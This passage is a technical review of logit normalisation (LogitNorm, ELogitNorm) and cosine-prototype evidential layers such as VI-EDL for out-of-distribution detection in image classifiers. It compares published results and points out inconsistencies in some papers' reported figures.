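A penalty counteracts the incentive to increase the logits, whereas logit normalisation removes it by computing the training loss only from the direction of the logit vector. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method, LogitNorm, for ordinary softmax classifiers. It made their OOD detection much better, but it does not transfer directly to evidential classifiers, because vacuity depends on the overall level of the logits, which softmax ignores.

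### Why cross-entropy rewards larger logits

The logit norm ‖o‖ is the length of the vector o of all K logits. Multiplying every logit by the same number above 1 does not change which logit is largest, so the prediction stays the same. But it widens the gaps between logits, which raises the softmax probability of the predicted class and lowers the loss if that class is correct.

For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.67 and, if that class is correct, a cross-entropy loss of 0.41. Doubling the logits changes these to 0.87 and 0.14, and multiplying them by five gives 0.993 and 0.007. The predicted class stays the same. Once the network gets most training images right, it can therefore easily keep lowering the loss by making all logits larger.

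Wei and colleagues tracked the average logit norm while training WRN-40-2, a 40-layer image network, on CIFAR-10. The norm rose for CIFAR-10 images and also for SVHN house numbers, which were not in the training data. In the trained network, it averaged 12.8 for CIFAR-10 and 10.9 for SVHN, or 85% of the CIFAR-10 average.

### The loss and its temperature

LogitNorm divides the logits by their own norm and by a constant τ, the temperature, before applying softmax cross-entropy. With c as the correct class, the loss is:

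−log [ exp(o_c/(τ‖o‖)) / sum over k of exp(o_k/(τ‖o‖)) ]

The normalised logits always have length 1/τ. Scaling the original logits up or down no longer changes the loss, so training can lower the loss only by changing their direction.

Wei and colleagues prove that the loss cannot fall below log(1 + (K − 1)e^(−2/τ)). Their bound assumes a correct logit of 1/τ and wrong logits of −1/τ, but a vector with all those values would be longer than 1/τ. The largest gap that the fixed length allows is √(K/(K − 1))/τ, and putting it in place of 2/τ gives the actual minimum. With ten classes:

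| τ | Length of divided logits | Lower bound | Actual minimum | Highest probability of the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.42 | 0.24 |
| 0.04 | 25 | 2 × 10⁻²¹ | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.00 |

At τ = 1, the network could give the correct class a probability of at most 24% during training. Wei and colleagues warn that such a high minimum loss makes optimisation difficult, and they use τ = 0.04 for CIFAR-10. The divided logits then have a norm of 25, about twice what cross-entropy produced. At this setting, LogitNorm still lets the network become almost certain about its training images, but the certainty has to come from the direction of the logits.

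### Results in softmax classifiers

Wei and colleagues trained WRN-40-2 for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and averaged five runs. They chose τ by using Gaussian noise as validation OOD data, which required a separate training run for each candidate value. The detection score was the highest softmax probability, and FPR95 changed as follows:

| OOD images | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, LogitNorm | CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | CIFAR-100, LogitNorm |
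|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 64.1% | 28.6% | 84.1% | 70.7% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 50.3% | 8.0% | 79.1% | 46.0% |
| Cropped scenes (LSUN) | 33.3% | 2.4% | 67.9% | 13.9% |
| Resized scenes (LSUN) | 42.5% | 10.9% | 82.2% | 68.7% |
| Scenes (iSUN) | 46.6% | 12.3% | 84.5% | 71.5% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 60.2% | 31.6% | 81.1% | 80.2% |
| Average | 49.52% | 15.65% | 79.82% | 58.49% |

Accuracy hardly changed, at 94.7% on CIFAR-10 and 75.1% on CIFAR-100. The gains on CIFAR-100 were smaller and varied more across datasets. More than half of the average improvement came from the datasets of cropped scenes and house numbers, while the result for Places365 barely changed.

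The gains were also smaller with the energy score, which is closer to vacuity. Average FPR95 fell from 26.8% to 19.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 70.9% to 65.5% on CIFAR-100. To get these results, Wei and colleagues multiplied the LogitNorm logits by 10 for CIFAR-10 and by 100 for CIFAR-100 before computing the energy.

They also tried the obvious alternative of adding a penalty proportional to the logit norm to ordinary cross-entropy:

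| Training loss | Norm, CIFAR-10 images | Norm, SVHN images | Ratio | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.80 | 10.91 | 1.2 | 49.5% |
| Cross-entropy with norm penalty | 1.90 | 1.74 | 1.1 | 57.6% |
| LogitNorm | 1.48 | 0.49 | 3.0 | 15.7% |

The penalty shrank the logits of familiar and unfamiliar images almost equally, and detection got worse. A strong penalty sometimes prevented training from converging. LogitNorm also produced small logit norms, but the norms for familiar images were three times as large as those for SVHN images.

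This difference matters at test time because Wei and colleagues compute the softmax score from the unnormalised logits. The norm has no effect on the training loss, yet it becomes a much better indicator of whether an input is familiar. They leave a theoretical explanation to future work.

The small norms make the raw probabilities far too low. With ten classes and a norm of 1.48, no class can have a probability above 35%. The expected calibration error on CIFAR-10 was 67%, against 3% for cross-entropy. Dividing all logits by one constant fitted on held-out data reduced the error to 0.4%, against 0.7% for cross-entropy with the same correction.

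### Feature collapse and Extended Logit Normalization

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* that LogitNorm damages the features in two ways. They call the first dimensional collapse: in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the features varied almost entirely along a few directions, so the network may have lost information that other detectors or tasks need.

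The other problem, origin collapse, is that OOD features gather around the zero vector. Ding and colleagues trained a network with only two features and plotted CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. The SVHN images clustered near the origin even with cross-entropy, and Ding and colleagues argue that LogitNorm strengthens the effect. The logit norm is roughly proportional to the feature norm, so LogitNorm in effect divides by the distance from the origin, which is smallest at a single point.

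Their measurements support the proportionality, but the bound they prove for it doesn't hold in general. With 512 features and ten classes, a feature vector can be long and still be perpendicular to every class's weights, which gives logits near zero. The LogitNorm loss also doesn't pull features towards the origin, since shrinking the logits doesn't change it. Weight decay is more likely to move them there, because it shrinks the weights at every step and, under LogitNorm, the loss no longer counteracts this.

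Origin collapse helps some OOD detectors and harms others. *GEODE* (2026) describes this trade-off for a loss that pulls the features of artificial OOD examples to zero. Their logits also come close to zero, which helps detectors that use softmax probabilities or energy. But a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training features loses the local detail it needs. Similarly, *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that forcing each class into a tight cluster worsened OOD detection, although its own detector benefits from scaling features to unit length.

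Ding and colleagues replace the logit norm with the average distance from the feature vector f to the decision boundaries. If p is the predicted class, w_k the weight vector of class k and o_k its logit, the new scaling factor is:

D(f) = average over all k other than p of (o_p − o_k) / ‖w_p − w_k‖

Extended Logit Normalization (ELogitNorm) divides the logits by D(f) and needs no τ. D is zero wherever all classes have equal logits. With 512 features and ten classes, this is a 503-dimensional region instead of a single point. The ELogitNorm paper also found that the features varied along more directions than under LogitNorm.

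ELogitNorm again lets training lower the loss on a correctly classified image by enlarging the last layer's weights, though not by enlarging the features. Ignoring biases, doubling the features doubles both the logits and D, so the loss stays the same. Doubling the weights doubles the logits but leaves D unchanged, because the weights appear in both its numerator and its denominator. The loss then falls, as it does under cross-entropy.

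Ding and colleagues tested the losses on the OpenOOD benchmark with the highest softmax probability as the score. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch, except on the full ImageNet, where they fine-tuned a ResNet-50. The table gives average AUROC:

| Training data | OOD type | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm | ELogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.7% | 96.7% | 96.6% |
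| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.3% | 78.5% | 79.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.8% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Near | 83.3% | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Far | 90.1% | 93.0% | 93.6% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Near | 76.0% | 74.6% | 76.9% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Far | 85.2% | 91.5% | 93.2% |

The ELogitNorm figures for CIFAR-10 are averages of its scores on the individual datasets. Ding and colleagues report slightly higher averages (92.9% and 96.7%), which do not match those scores. The two normalised losses perform almost equally well on CIFAR-10.

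Both losses clearly improve detection of far-OOD images. They also improve near-OOD detection on CIFAR-10, but LogitNorm does worse than cross-entropy on the other three datasets, and ELogitNorm does worse on two of them. On CIFAR-100, ELogitNorm lowered near-OOD AUROC with all six detection scores that Ding and colleagues tried. ELogitNorm's clearest advantage over LogitNorm is that it works with more kinds of detector, such as ReAct, which did badly on LogitNorm networks.

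They also found that LogitNorm slightly reduced accuracy. After 200 epochs on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 77.5% with cross-entropy, 76.1% with LogitNorm and 77.4% with ELogitNorm.

### What normalisation does to vacuity

If an evidential classifier also normalised its logits at test time, it would lose much of the information that vacuity depends on. The next table shows four inputs to a ten-class network with exponential evidence. For the last column, every logit vector is rescaled to a norm of 8.5, the norm of the first.

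| Logits | Softmax confidence | Vacuity | Vacuity at equal norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 6, nine at −2 | 0.997 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| One at 2, nine at −0.67 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| All at −2 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| All at 2 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The first two inputs have logits in the same direction, so they get the same evidence after rescaling. The evidence no longer reflects that the classifier has much less support for the second input. Rescaling preserves some information, because logits that are all negative point in the opposite direction from logits that are all positive.

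Experiments on another detector support the same conclusion. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) detects OOD images from the curvature of a function of the features. On 200 ImageNet classes, fully normalising the features made the curvature of familiar and unfamiliar images nearly identical, and detection became much worse. Partial normalisation, which keeps some of the difference in norm, improved FPR95 by eight points.

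An evidential classifier could instead follow Wei and colleagues and normalise only inside the training loss, then compute evidence from the original logits. This keeps the differences in norm but gives the logits the wrong average. The LogitNorm loss is lowest when a training image's logits average zero, because adding the same constant to every logit uses up part of the fixed length without widening the gaps between classes. With exponential evidence, logits that average zero give at least K units of evidence in total, so vacuity cannot exceed 0.5.

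We can estimate the effect from the average logit norms, which are 1.48 for CIFAR-10 and 0.49 for SVHN. If each image's logits point as directly as possible to one class, vacuity is 0.46 for CIFAR-10 and 0.50 for SVHN. SVHN correctly gets the higher value, but the gap is too small for any sensible fixed cut-off to separate the two datasets. Even an OOD image whose logits have collapsed to the origin has a vacuity of only 0.5, because exp(0) gives every class one unit of evidence. The same logits would give maximum uncertainty in a softmax classifier.

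A multiplier and an offset could correct this. Multiplying the logits in the example by 10 and subtracting 8 changes the two vacuities to 0.02 and 0.996. These constants are illustrative, and those for a real network would have to be chosen using validation data. The norms of individual images also vary around the averages, so the vacuities would be less cleanly separated than in the example.

ELogitNorm controls the level of evidence even less. Adding the same number to every logit changes neither the distances to the decision boundaries nor the softmax probabilities, so the loss doesn't depend on that level.

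Chun, Park and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evidential Transformation Network* that ordinary cross-entropy has this problem too. A network can bring the loss close to zero by raising the correct logit or by lowering the wrong ones. With ten classes, a correct logit of 20 and wrong logits of 0 give the same softmax probabilities as a correct logit of 0 and wrong logits of −20. The first set produces nearly 500 million units of exponential evidence and a vacuity of about 0, while the second produces only one unit and a vacuity of about 0.91.

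Leaving out the added 1, so that alpha_k = exp(o_k), does not solve this. In the second case S is about 1, so K/S is 10. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (Hayta, Laus and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats K/S in such models as a measure of how spread out the Dirichlet is, rather than as ordinary vacuity.

Chun and colleagues respond by learning the scale instead of using a fixed one. They leave a trained classifier unchanged and add a small network, trained with an evidential loss, that predicts how to rescale the logits for each input before they are converted to evidence. On image classification and question answering, the method gave better uncertainty estimates than other methods that work on already trained models, without reducing accuracy.

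### Whether anyone has tested it in an evidential network

No published study appears to have tested logit normalisation in an evidential classifier. The gains that Wei and colleagues and Ding and colleagues report are a reason to run the experiment, but they do not predict its result.

*Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one of two recent evidential methods that use related ideas, writes evidence as a strength multiplied by a direction, which specifies how the classes share the evidence. But this only rewrites the network's output, and the strength still varies with the input. The paper does not compare its method with LogitNorm.

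Tang and colleagues come closer by removing the norms one step earlier, with a last layer that computes evidence from the cosine between the feature vector and each class's prototype. They compare this method with a softmax network, an ensemble and five evidential or related methods, but none of these normalises its logits, so the results cannot show whether normalising the features works better than normalising the logits.

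## Replacing the last layer with cosine prototypes

VI-EDL, the method of Tang and colleagues, combines its full KL penalty with a new last layer. The layer compares the direction of the feature vector with that of each class's prototype, a learned reference vector. It ignores the length of the feature vector, which limits the evidence any input can receive. But training can change that limit, and an unfamiliar input can still receive evidence close to it.

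### How the layer computes evidence

For a feature vector x and the prototype r_k of class k, the evidence is:

e_k = softplus(γ × (cos(x, r_k) − m))

1. The network computes x as usual. In a ResNet-18, x has 512 numbers.
2. The layer divides x and r_k by their lengths and multiplies them, which gives the cosine of the angle between them.
3. It subtracts the margin m, which acts as a threshold for how similar an input must be to count as support.
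4. It multiplies the result by the scale γ, because a cosine alone is too small to express much evidence.
5. Softplus removes negative values.

All classes share γ and m, which the network learns along with the prototypes. The Dirichlet parameters and vacuity follow from e_k as before.

A cosine cannot exceed 1, so if γ is positive, the evidence for a class cannot exceed softplus(γ(1 − m)). The values in the table are for ten classes and m = 0.5, with evidence for only one class.

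| Cosine | Evidence, γ = 10 | Vacuity, γ = 10 | Evidence, γ = 100 | Vacuity, γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.82 | 20 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 4.0 | 0.71 | 40 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.67 | 50 | 0.17 |

The ceiling on evidence can also be too low. With γ = 10, an image that matches its prototype perfectly still gets a probability of only 40% for the correct class. For vacuity to fall to 0.1 at this margin, γ must be at least 180 with ten classes and 1,800 with a hundred. At 1,800, a change of 0.01 in the cosine changes the evidence by 18 units, so the output is very sensitive to small changes in direction.

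### The effect on oversized features

The four inputs from the rescaling test show what the cosine layer fixes. We set γ to 45 and m to 0.5 so that the familiar image has the same vacuity under both layers.

| Input | Feature norm | Cosine | Vacuity, linear layer | Vacuity, cosine layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | 20 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| OOD, large and poorly aligned | 60 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
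| OOD, normal size and well aligned | 20 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| OOD, small and well aligned | 8 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

The layer removes the false confidence on the second input, but it makes the fourth look exactly like a familiar image.

Ignoring the norm accounts for only part of the improvement on the second input. Rescaling alone raised its vacuity to 0.56, and the rest of the improvement comes from the margin, which cancels the evidence from a cosine of 0.40. The term −γm is a negative bias that all classes share, so a linear layer with such a bias could have a similar effect once the features have equal lengths.

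The ceiling also limits how much more evidence an unfamiliar input can get than a familiar one. If familiar images typically have a cosine of c with their prototype and γ is large, no input can get more than (1 − m)/(c − m) times their evidence for any one class. With m = 0.5, this limit is 1.25 times when c = 0.9 but five times when c = 0.6, so it is only useful if training aligns familiar images closely with their prototypes.

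The margin can also make an ambiguous image's vacuity about as high as that of a completely unfamiliar one. Suppose the prototypes are at right angles to each other and γ is 100. An image equally similar to two classes has a cosine of at most 0.71 with each, which gives at most 41 units of evidence in total and a vacuity of at least 0.19. An image equally similar to five classes has a cosine of at most 0.45 with each, which is below the margin, so its vacuity is almost 1.

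### Training the layer and choosing its settings

Gradient descent trains the backbone, prototypes, γ and m together. The loss is squared error plus the full KL penalty, whose weight rises linearly during a warm-up. Tang and colleagues trained for 30 epochs using Adam, with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 256 images.

They give no starting values for γ and m, and a poor choice can prevent learning. Random prototypes in 512 dimensions are almost at right angles to any feature vector, so the first cosines are close to 0. With γ = 100 and m = 0.5, the input to softplus is about −50, where its gradient is almost zero, so every training image starts in the zero-evidence region. Starting with m = 0 avoids this because the initial evidence for each class is about 0.69.

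The formula also allows γ to become negative, which would make the layer give higher scores to features that point away from a prototype. Learning the logarithm of γ instead of γ keeps γ positive.

Another choice is whether to fix the length of the prototypes. Their length does not affect the evidence, but a training step of the same size rotates a long vector less than a short one, so prototypes that grow longer learn more slowly. In *SpHOR*, Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2025) recognise unknown classes with similar class vectors, which they keep at length 1 throughout training. They warn that their main loss can reach its minimum even when the class vectors nearly coincide, and they add a penalty that pushes them towards right angles. VI-EDL has no such penalty.

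### Keeping the ceiling in place

The ceiling is fixed only while γ and m are fixed. When the cosine for the correct class is above the margin m, raising γ increases the evidence for that class, which always lowers the squared error. Lowering m also raises the ceiling, but it increases the evidence for every class on every input. Without a penalty, the cosine layer therefore keeps the incentive for unlimited evidence but concentrates it in two numbers, which are easy to monitor.

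In a short training run, the starting value of γ can matter more than the loss. Adam changes a parameter by at most roughly the learning rate at each step. Thirty epochs on CIFAR-10 take about 5,900 steps, so γ can rise by only about 6 at a learning rate of 0.001. A network that starts with γ = 10 and keeps m at 0.5 would end with a ceiling of at most about 8 units. A longer run or a higher learning rate could raise the ceiling much further.

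The full KL penalty stops the growth, because the loss pushes γ back down once the evidence for familiar images exceeds the target. With ten classes, β = 0.01 gives a target of about 38 units. If familiar images have a cosine of 0.9 and m stays at 0.5, γ settles near 95 and the ceiling is about 48 units.

At β = 0.5, the value Tang and colleagues report for CIFAR-10, the target is about 0.35 units. An input at the margin gets 0.69 units, so a network that reached this target would place its training images below the margin. The penalty would then limit the evidence, and the ceiling would have little effect.

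A simpler way to guarantee an upper limit on the evidence is to fix γ and m before training. A vacuity of u on familiar images with a typical cosine of c requires a scale of approximately γ = K(1/u − 1)/(c − m). The typical cosine has to be measured in a trial run. Changing γ can change the cosines the network learns, so the final network needs to be checked.

### Unfamiliar inputs that still get high evidence

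A trained network represents unfamiliar images with the same limited set of features it has learned, so an unfamiliar image can still have a high cosine with a prototype. Tang and colleagues argue that such an input will "naturally" have a low cosine with every prototype and so get almost no evidence. This is true of a random direction in 512 dimensions, whose cosine with any given prototype is typically within 0.1 of zero, but a trained network does not produce random directions.

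Work on ordinary classifiers supports the weaker claim that unfamiliar inputs tend to have lower cosines. *Classifier-head Informed Feature Masking and Prototype-based Logit Smoothing for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) adjusts the logits using the cosine between an image's features and the prototype of its predicted class, because this cosine is generally smaller for OOD images. *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) also concludes that cosine similarity is a suitable indicator of OOD inputs. Individual OOD images could still align closely with a prototype.

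A network is most likely to place a new class close to a known one when the two resemble each other. Bahavan and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on five types of skin cancer that then receives a sixth. If the network relies on features that all the types share, it places the sixth close to a known type, often with high confidence. A cosine layer would then give an image of the sixth type nearly as much evidence as an image of a known type.

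Non-negative features make high cosines more likely. A ResNet-18 averages the outputs of a ReLU, so its features are never negative. *Minimizing Chebyshev Prototype Risk Magically Mitigates the Perils of Overfitting* (2024) points out that every component of such a vector lies between 0 and 1 after normalisation. Two such vectors cannot have a negative cosine, and even unrelated ones usually have a cosine well above zero. If we draw 512 numbers for each vector from a normal distribution with mean zero and set the negative ones to zero, the cosine is about 0.32. If each component is instead the average of 16 numbers produced this way, as when a network averages over image positions, the cosine rises to about 0.88.

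Learned prototypes can contain negative numbers, so unlike prototypes computed as class averages, they can cancel out what all feature vectors have in common. With either kind, the margin has to be higher than the cosines between the features of unfamiliar images and the prototypes, and only measurements on OOD data can confirm that it is.

The cosine layer also makes the evidence approach a constant far from the training data, because the direction of a ReLU network's features converges as the input grows. That constant is not guaranteed to be low.

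Suppose a network has two feature units, and the prototypes of classes A and B each point along one of them. When an input is scaled by α, the units output α and 3. With γ = 100 and m = 0.5, class B gets 45 units of evidence at α = 1 and class A gets none. At α = 100, class A gets 50 units, the maximum, and class B gets none. The predicted class has changed from B to A, and the evidence for A stays at 50 however large the input becomes. A linear layer would do worse because its evidence for A would keep growing.

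### Whether earlier methods left evidence unrestricted

Tang and colleagues write that the earlier evidential methods they compare against do not restrict evidence for the correct class at all. This is true of the 2018 loss, but two of the other methods do restrict it in some way.

The first is I-EDL, from *Uncertainty Estimation by Fisher Information-based Evidential Deep Learning* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2023). It is designed to stop training from suppressing evidence for plausible but unlabelled classes. I-EDL multiplies each class's part of the squared-error loss by ψ′(alpha_k), the slope of the digamma function. The weight is 1.64 for a class with no evidence and about 0.01 for one with 100 units, so the loss concentrates on classes with little evidence. The weights come from the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the Dirichlet distribution responds to changes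 in its parameters.

I-EDL also subtracts the logarithm of this matrix's determinant from the loss. The determinant shrinks as evidence grows, so this term acts as a penalty on evidence. Deng and colleagues describe it as a safeguard against excessive evidence. When only the correct class has evidence e, the penalty grows roughly as 2 log e, while the data term shrinks towards zero. The loss therefore reaches its minimum at a finite amount of evidence, about 44 units with ten classes and a penalty weight of 0.01.

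In their ablation, Deng and colleagues trained models on five classes with five images each and tested how well they detected photographs of birds. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) was 76.5% for standard EDL, 79.7% with only the new penalty, 81.8% with only the new weights and 82.5% with both.

The second method, F-EDL (Yoon and Kim, 2025, *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*), replaces the Dirichlet with a mixture of K Dirichlets. Besides the parameters alpha_k, the network outputs a probability p_k for each class and a positive number τ. The k-th Dirichlet adds τ to alpha_k and has weight p_k. For a digit that could be a 7 or a 9, the mixture can have separate peaks near the two classes, where a single Dirichlet would have only one.

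F-EDL has no explicit penalty on evidence, but it applies spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch the differences between inputs. Yoon and Kim say this constrains the size of the outputs. The constraint is weak in practice because F-EDL computes alpha_k with an exponential. Even if no layer stretched distances, the logits of two small colour images could differ by about 55, so their alpha_k values could differ by a factor of about 10²⁴.

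Yoon and Kim tested whether epistemic uncertainty falls as the training set grows. Models trained toward a fixed evidence target fail this test. On training sets of between 500 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, F-EDL's average epistemic uncertainty fell steadily as the number of images increased, while standard EDL's showed no consistent trend.

### Results on photographs

Tang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 five times with each method. The OOD images were house numbers (SVHN), flowers and CIFAR-100.

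| Method | Accuracy | FPR95, house numbers | FPR95, flowers | FPR95, CIFAR-100 | Average AUROC, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 82.9% | 79.3% | 78.0% | 87.3% | 79.2% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 91.1% | 53.9% | 70.9% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| Standard EDL | 82.0% | 90.5% | 73.6% | 70.6% | 81.7% |
| I-EDL | 87.3% | 69.1% | 59.5% | 63.0% | 84.8% |
| Re-EDL | 90.1% | 57.7% | 66.7% | 57.7% | 88.3% |
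| F-EDL | 89.3% | 45.4% | 57.1% | 61.4% | 85.6% |
| VI-EDL | 92.3% | 19.1% | 56.1% | 65.6% | 89.7% |

The largest gain was on house numbers, where VI-EDL had an FPR95 of 19.11%, against 90.47% for standard EDL. On CIFAR-100, which contains objects similar to those in CIFAR-10, its FPR95 was 65.61%, worse than Re-EDL (57.74%), F-EDL, I-EDL and the ensemble. Its AUROC there was 87.55%, almost the same as Re-EDL's 87.40%. This pattern fits the weakness of a cosine layer, since images of similar objects are the most likely to align with a known prototype.

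The paper's AUROC averages for two of the methods don't match the values in their rows. It reports 91.33% for VI-EDL, but the three values in that row (93.62%, 87.86% and 87.55%) average 89.68%. For Re-EDL, it reports 89.61% instead of 88.28%. With the corrected averages, VI-EDL still comes first, but its lead over Re-EDL shrinks from 1.7 to 1.4 percentage points.

The comparison methods may have performed below their potential. The softmax network reached 83% accuracy, well below the roughly 95% that Wei and colleagues reached with a different network and 200 epochs of training. An ensemble of five networks was eight points more accurate, which suggests that the single networks were far from fully trained.

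The other methods also rank differently than in earlier results. In Yoon and Kim's experiments with VGG-16, another convolutional network, F-EDL had an AUPR of 91.2% on house numbers, and R-EDL, the predecessor of Re-EDL, had 85.0%. In the VI-EDL comparison, Re-EDL had a higher AUROC on house numbers (90.9%) than F-EDL (82.2%), although F-EDL had the better FPR95. The networks and measures differ, so both results can be correct.

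Tang and colleagues also report surprisingly little variation between runs. For standard EDL on house numbers, their standard deviation over five runs is 0.15 points in AUROC, whereas Deng and colleagues report 3.7 points in AUPR, also over five runs.

### Results on medical images

For the medical test, the networks learned to classify blood cells from BloodMNIST. The OOD images came from three other medical collections, and the table gives AUROC.

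| OOD images | Standard EDL | I-EDL | Re-EDL | F-EDL | VI-EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal tissue (PathMNIST) | 31.3% | 61.3% | 57.3% | 41.0% | 72.0% |
| Kidney cells (TissueMNIST) | 43.0% | 53.2% | 59.9% | 53.3% | 76.3% |
| Abdominal CT scans (OrganMNIST) | 15.3% | 37.8% | 52.5% | 52.6% | 77.5% |

Standard EDL's AUROC was below 50% on all three, so it was usually more confident on the unfamiliar images than on blood cells. For CT scans this happened in about 85% of pairs, so reversing its ranking would have given an AUROC of about 85%, better than VI-EDL's. The network could therefore tell CT scans from blood cells, but it wrongly tended to assign more evidence to the CT scans.

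Oversized features could cause such a reversal, as Tang and colleagues believe. They could have tested this directly by rescaling the trained networks' features to a common length, but they did not.

VI-EDL improved every result, but it still did poorly on images so unlike blood cells. FPR95 was 33% for colorectal tissue, 25% for kidney cells and 53% for CT scans. If FPR95 here means the share of OOD inputs accepted, the model made some very confident mistakes on kidney cells. Three-quarters of the kidney images would then have higher vacuity than 95% of the blood cells. Since AUROC was only 76%, the remaining quarter must on average have lower vacuity than at least 79% of the blood cells.

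Tang and colleagues also paired an ID image with the OOD image whose pixels were most similar and plotted each method's output. In their examples, VI-EDL gave the OOD image less evidence than the other methods did. But images with similar pixels can have different features, so these pairs may not be the hardest cases for a cosine layer.

### Noise and bad weather

The noise test measured how well each method separates clean CIFAR-10 images from copies with added Gaussian noise. AUROC was:

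| Standard deviation of the noise | Standard EDL | I-EDL | Re-EDL | F-EDL | VI-EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 53.2% | 54.9% | 58.6% | 59.4% | 62.2% |
| 0.10 | 61.2% | 64.6% | 73.3% | 75.8% | 81.5% |
| 0.20 | 68.8% | 72.2% | 86.4% | 89.2% | 98.6% |

VI-EDL did best at every noise level, but its figures for the strongest noise are inconsistent. An FPR95 of 24.06% limits AUROC to at most 98.8%, because 24% of the noisy images must each score below at least 5% of the clean ones. The average AUROC over five runs is 98.59%, so close to this limit that the runs could hardly have differed. Their standard deviation could be at most about 0.6 points, but the paper reports 2.62.

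For the driving test, Tang and colleagues took 1,000 clear images from BDD100K, a collection of driving videos, and added artificial rain to half of them and fog to the rest. They compared average uncertainty on normal and altered scenes:

| Scenes | Re-EDL | F-EDL | VI-EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.2333 | 0.2500 | 0.4126 |
| Rain or fog | 0.2631 | 0.3148 | 0.5806 |
| Difference | 0.0298 | 0.0648 | 0.1680 |

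The paper gives the gap between VI-EDL's two averages as 0.1380, but the averages differ by 0.1680. Using the smaller figure, it reports that VI-EDL's gap is 4.63 times Re-EDL's and 2.13 times F-EDL's. If the averages are right, the ratios are 5.6 and 2.6.

A larger gap between average uncertainties does not show better detection, because uncertainty may vary more between images under one method than under another. The test results include neither that variation nor an AUROC. VI-EDL also has higher uncertainty on normal scenes. Relative to those scenes, its uncertainty rose by 41%, compared with 26% for F-EDL and 13% for Re-EDL.

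Rain, fog and noise also change the image without adding an unknown class. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis, 2025) evaluates an evidential classifier on five benchmarks for detecting unknown objects in driving scenes. The classifier was trained to separate familiar pixels from artificially inserted objects, and it had an average false positive rate of 2.5%. Its evidence is the exponential of ordinary logits, which has no upper limit. The two tests are not comparable, but this result shows a classifier can detect unknown objects well without a bounded layer when it trains on suitable outliers.

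### Whether the layer causes the improvement

Tang and colleagues tested the cosine layer and the full KL penalty separately on CIFAR-10. The last row shows the standard EDL results from their main comparison for reference. The last three columns show AUROC.

| Last layer | Penalty | Accuracy | House numbers | Flowers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | None | 66.9% | 33.3% | 65.1% | 61.8% |
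| Softplus | Full KL | 73.9% | 82.5% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Cosine | None | 80.3% | 81.5% | 78.2% | 78.8% |
| Cosine | Full KL | 92.3% | 93.6% | 87.9% | 87.6% |
| Standard EDL | Masked KL | 82.0% | 80.4% | 82.2% | 82.6% |

In the ablation, the cosine layer raised accuracy by 13 points without the penalty and 18 points with it, and it improved AUROC in every case. But the baseline in the first row is suspiciously weak. It should differ from standard EDL mainly in lacking the masked penalty, which Chen and colleagues removed without harming OOD detection. Yet its accuracy is 15 points lower than standard EDL's, and its AUROC on house numbers is 47 points lower.

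Compared with standard EDL, which is a stronger baseline, the cosine layer without a penalty was slightly less accurate. It was one point better on house numbers and about four points worse on the other two OOD sets. Only the combination of layer and penalty was clearly better than standard EDL. The two may work well only together, which would make sense if the penalty keeps γ under control, or the training settings may have suited only the combination. The ablation also doesn't separate the effects of normalising the features, adding a margin and learning the scale.

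### Other layers that use direction

Few other evidential classifiers compute evidence from the direction of the features. The most similar method may be the one in *Uncertainty-Aware Cross-Modal Remote Sensing Image-Text Retrieval via Evidential Learning* (2026), which matches satellite images with captions and derives evidence from their similarity. The paper says that poorly separated features weaken this evidence, and it adds a loss to improve them. This suggests that a similarity-based layer depends heavily on the features it receives.

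*SphUnc* (2026) also discards feature length, on the grounds that direction carries most of the meaning in some data. It describes each input by a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which resembles a normal distribution on the surface of a sphere. A concentration parameter κ sets how narrow the distribution is, and the method calculates uncertainty from κ. The method has no Dirichlet evidence, so its results do not apply to vacuity.

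SpHOR uses directions only while it learns the features. Bahavan and colleagues then discard the class vectors and train an ordinary classifier on features that keep their length. Their method improved AUROC by up to 5.2% on a benchmark of unknown classes that closely resemble known ones. VI-EDL had its weakest result on this kind of input, so training for better-separated directions could complement a cosine layer. No one appears to have tried this combination in an evidential classifier, and no independent group appears to have published a replication of VI-EDL, although its code is public.

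## Tying evidence to the training data through distance, density or model disagreement

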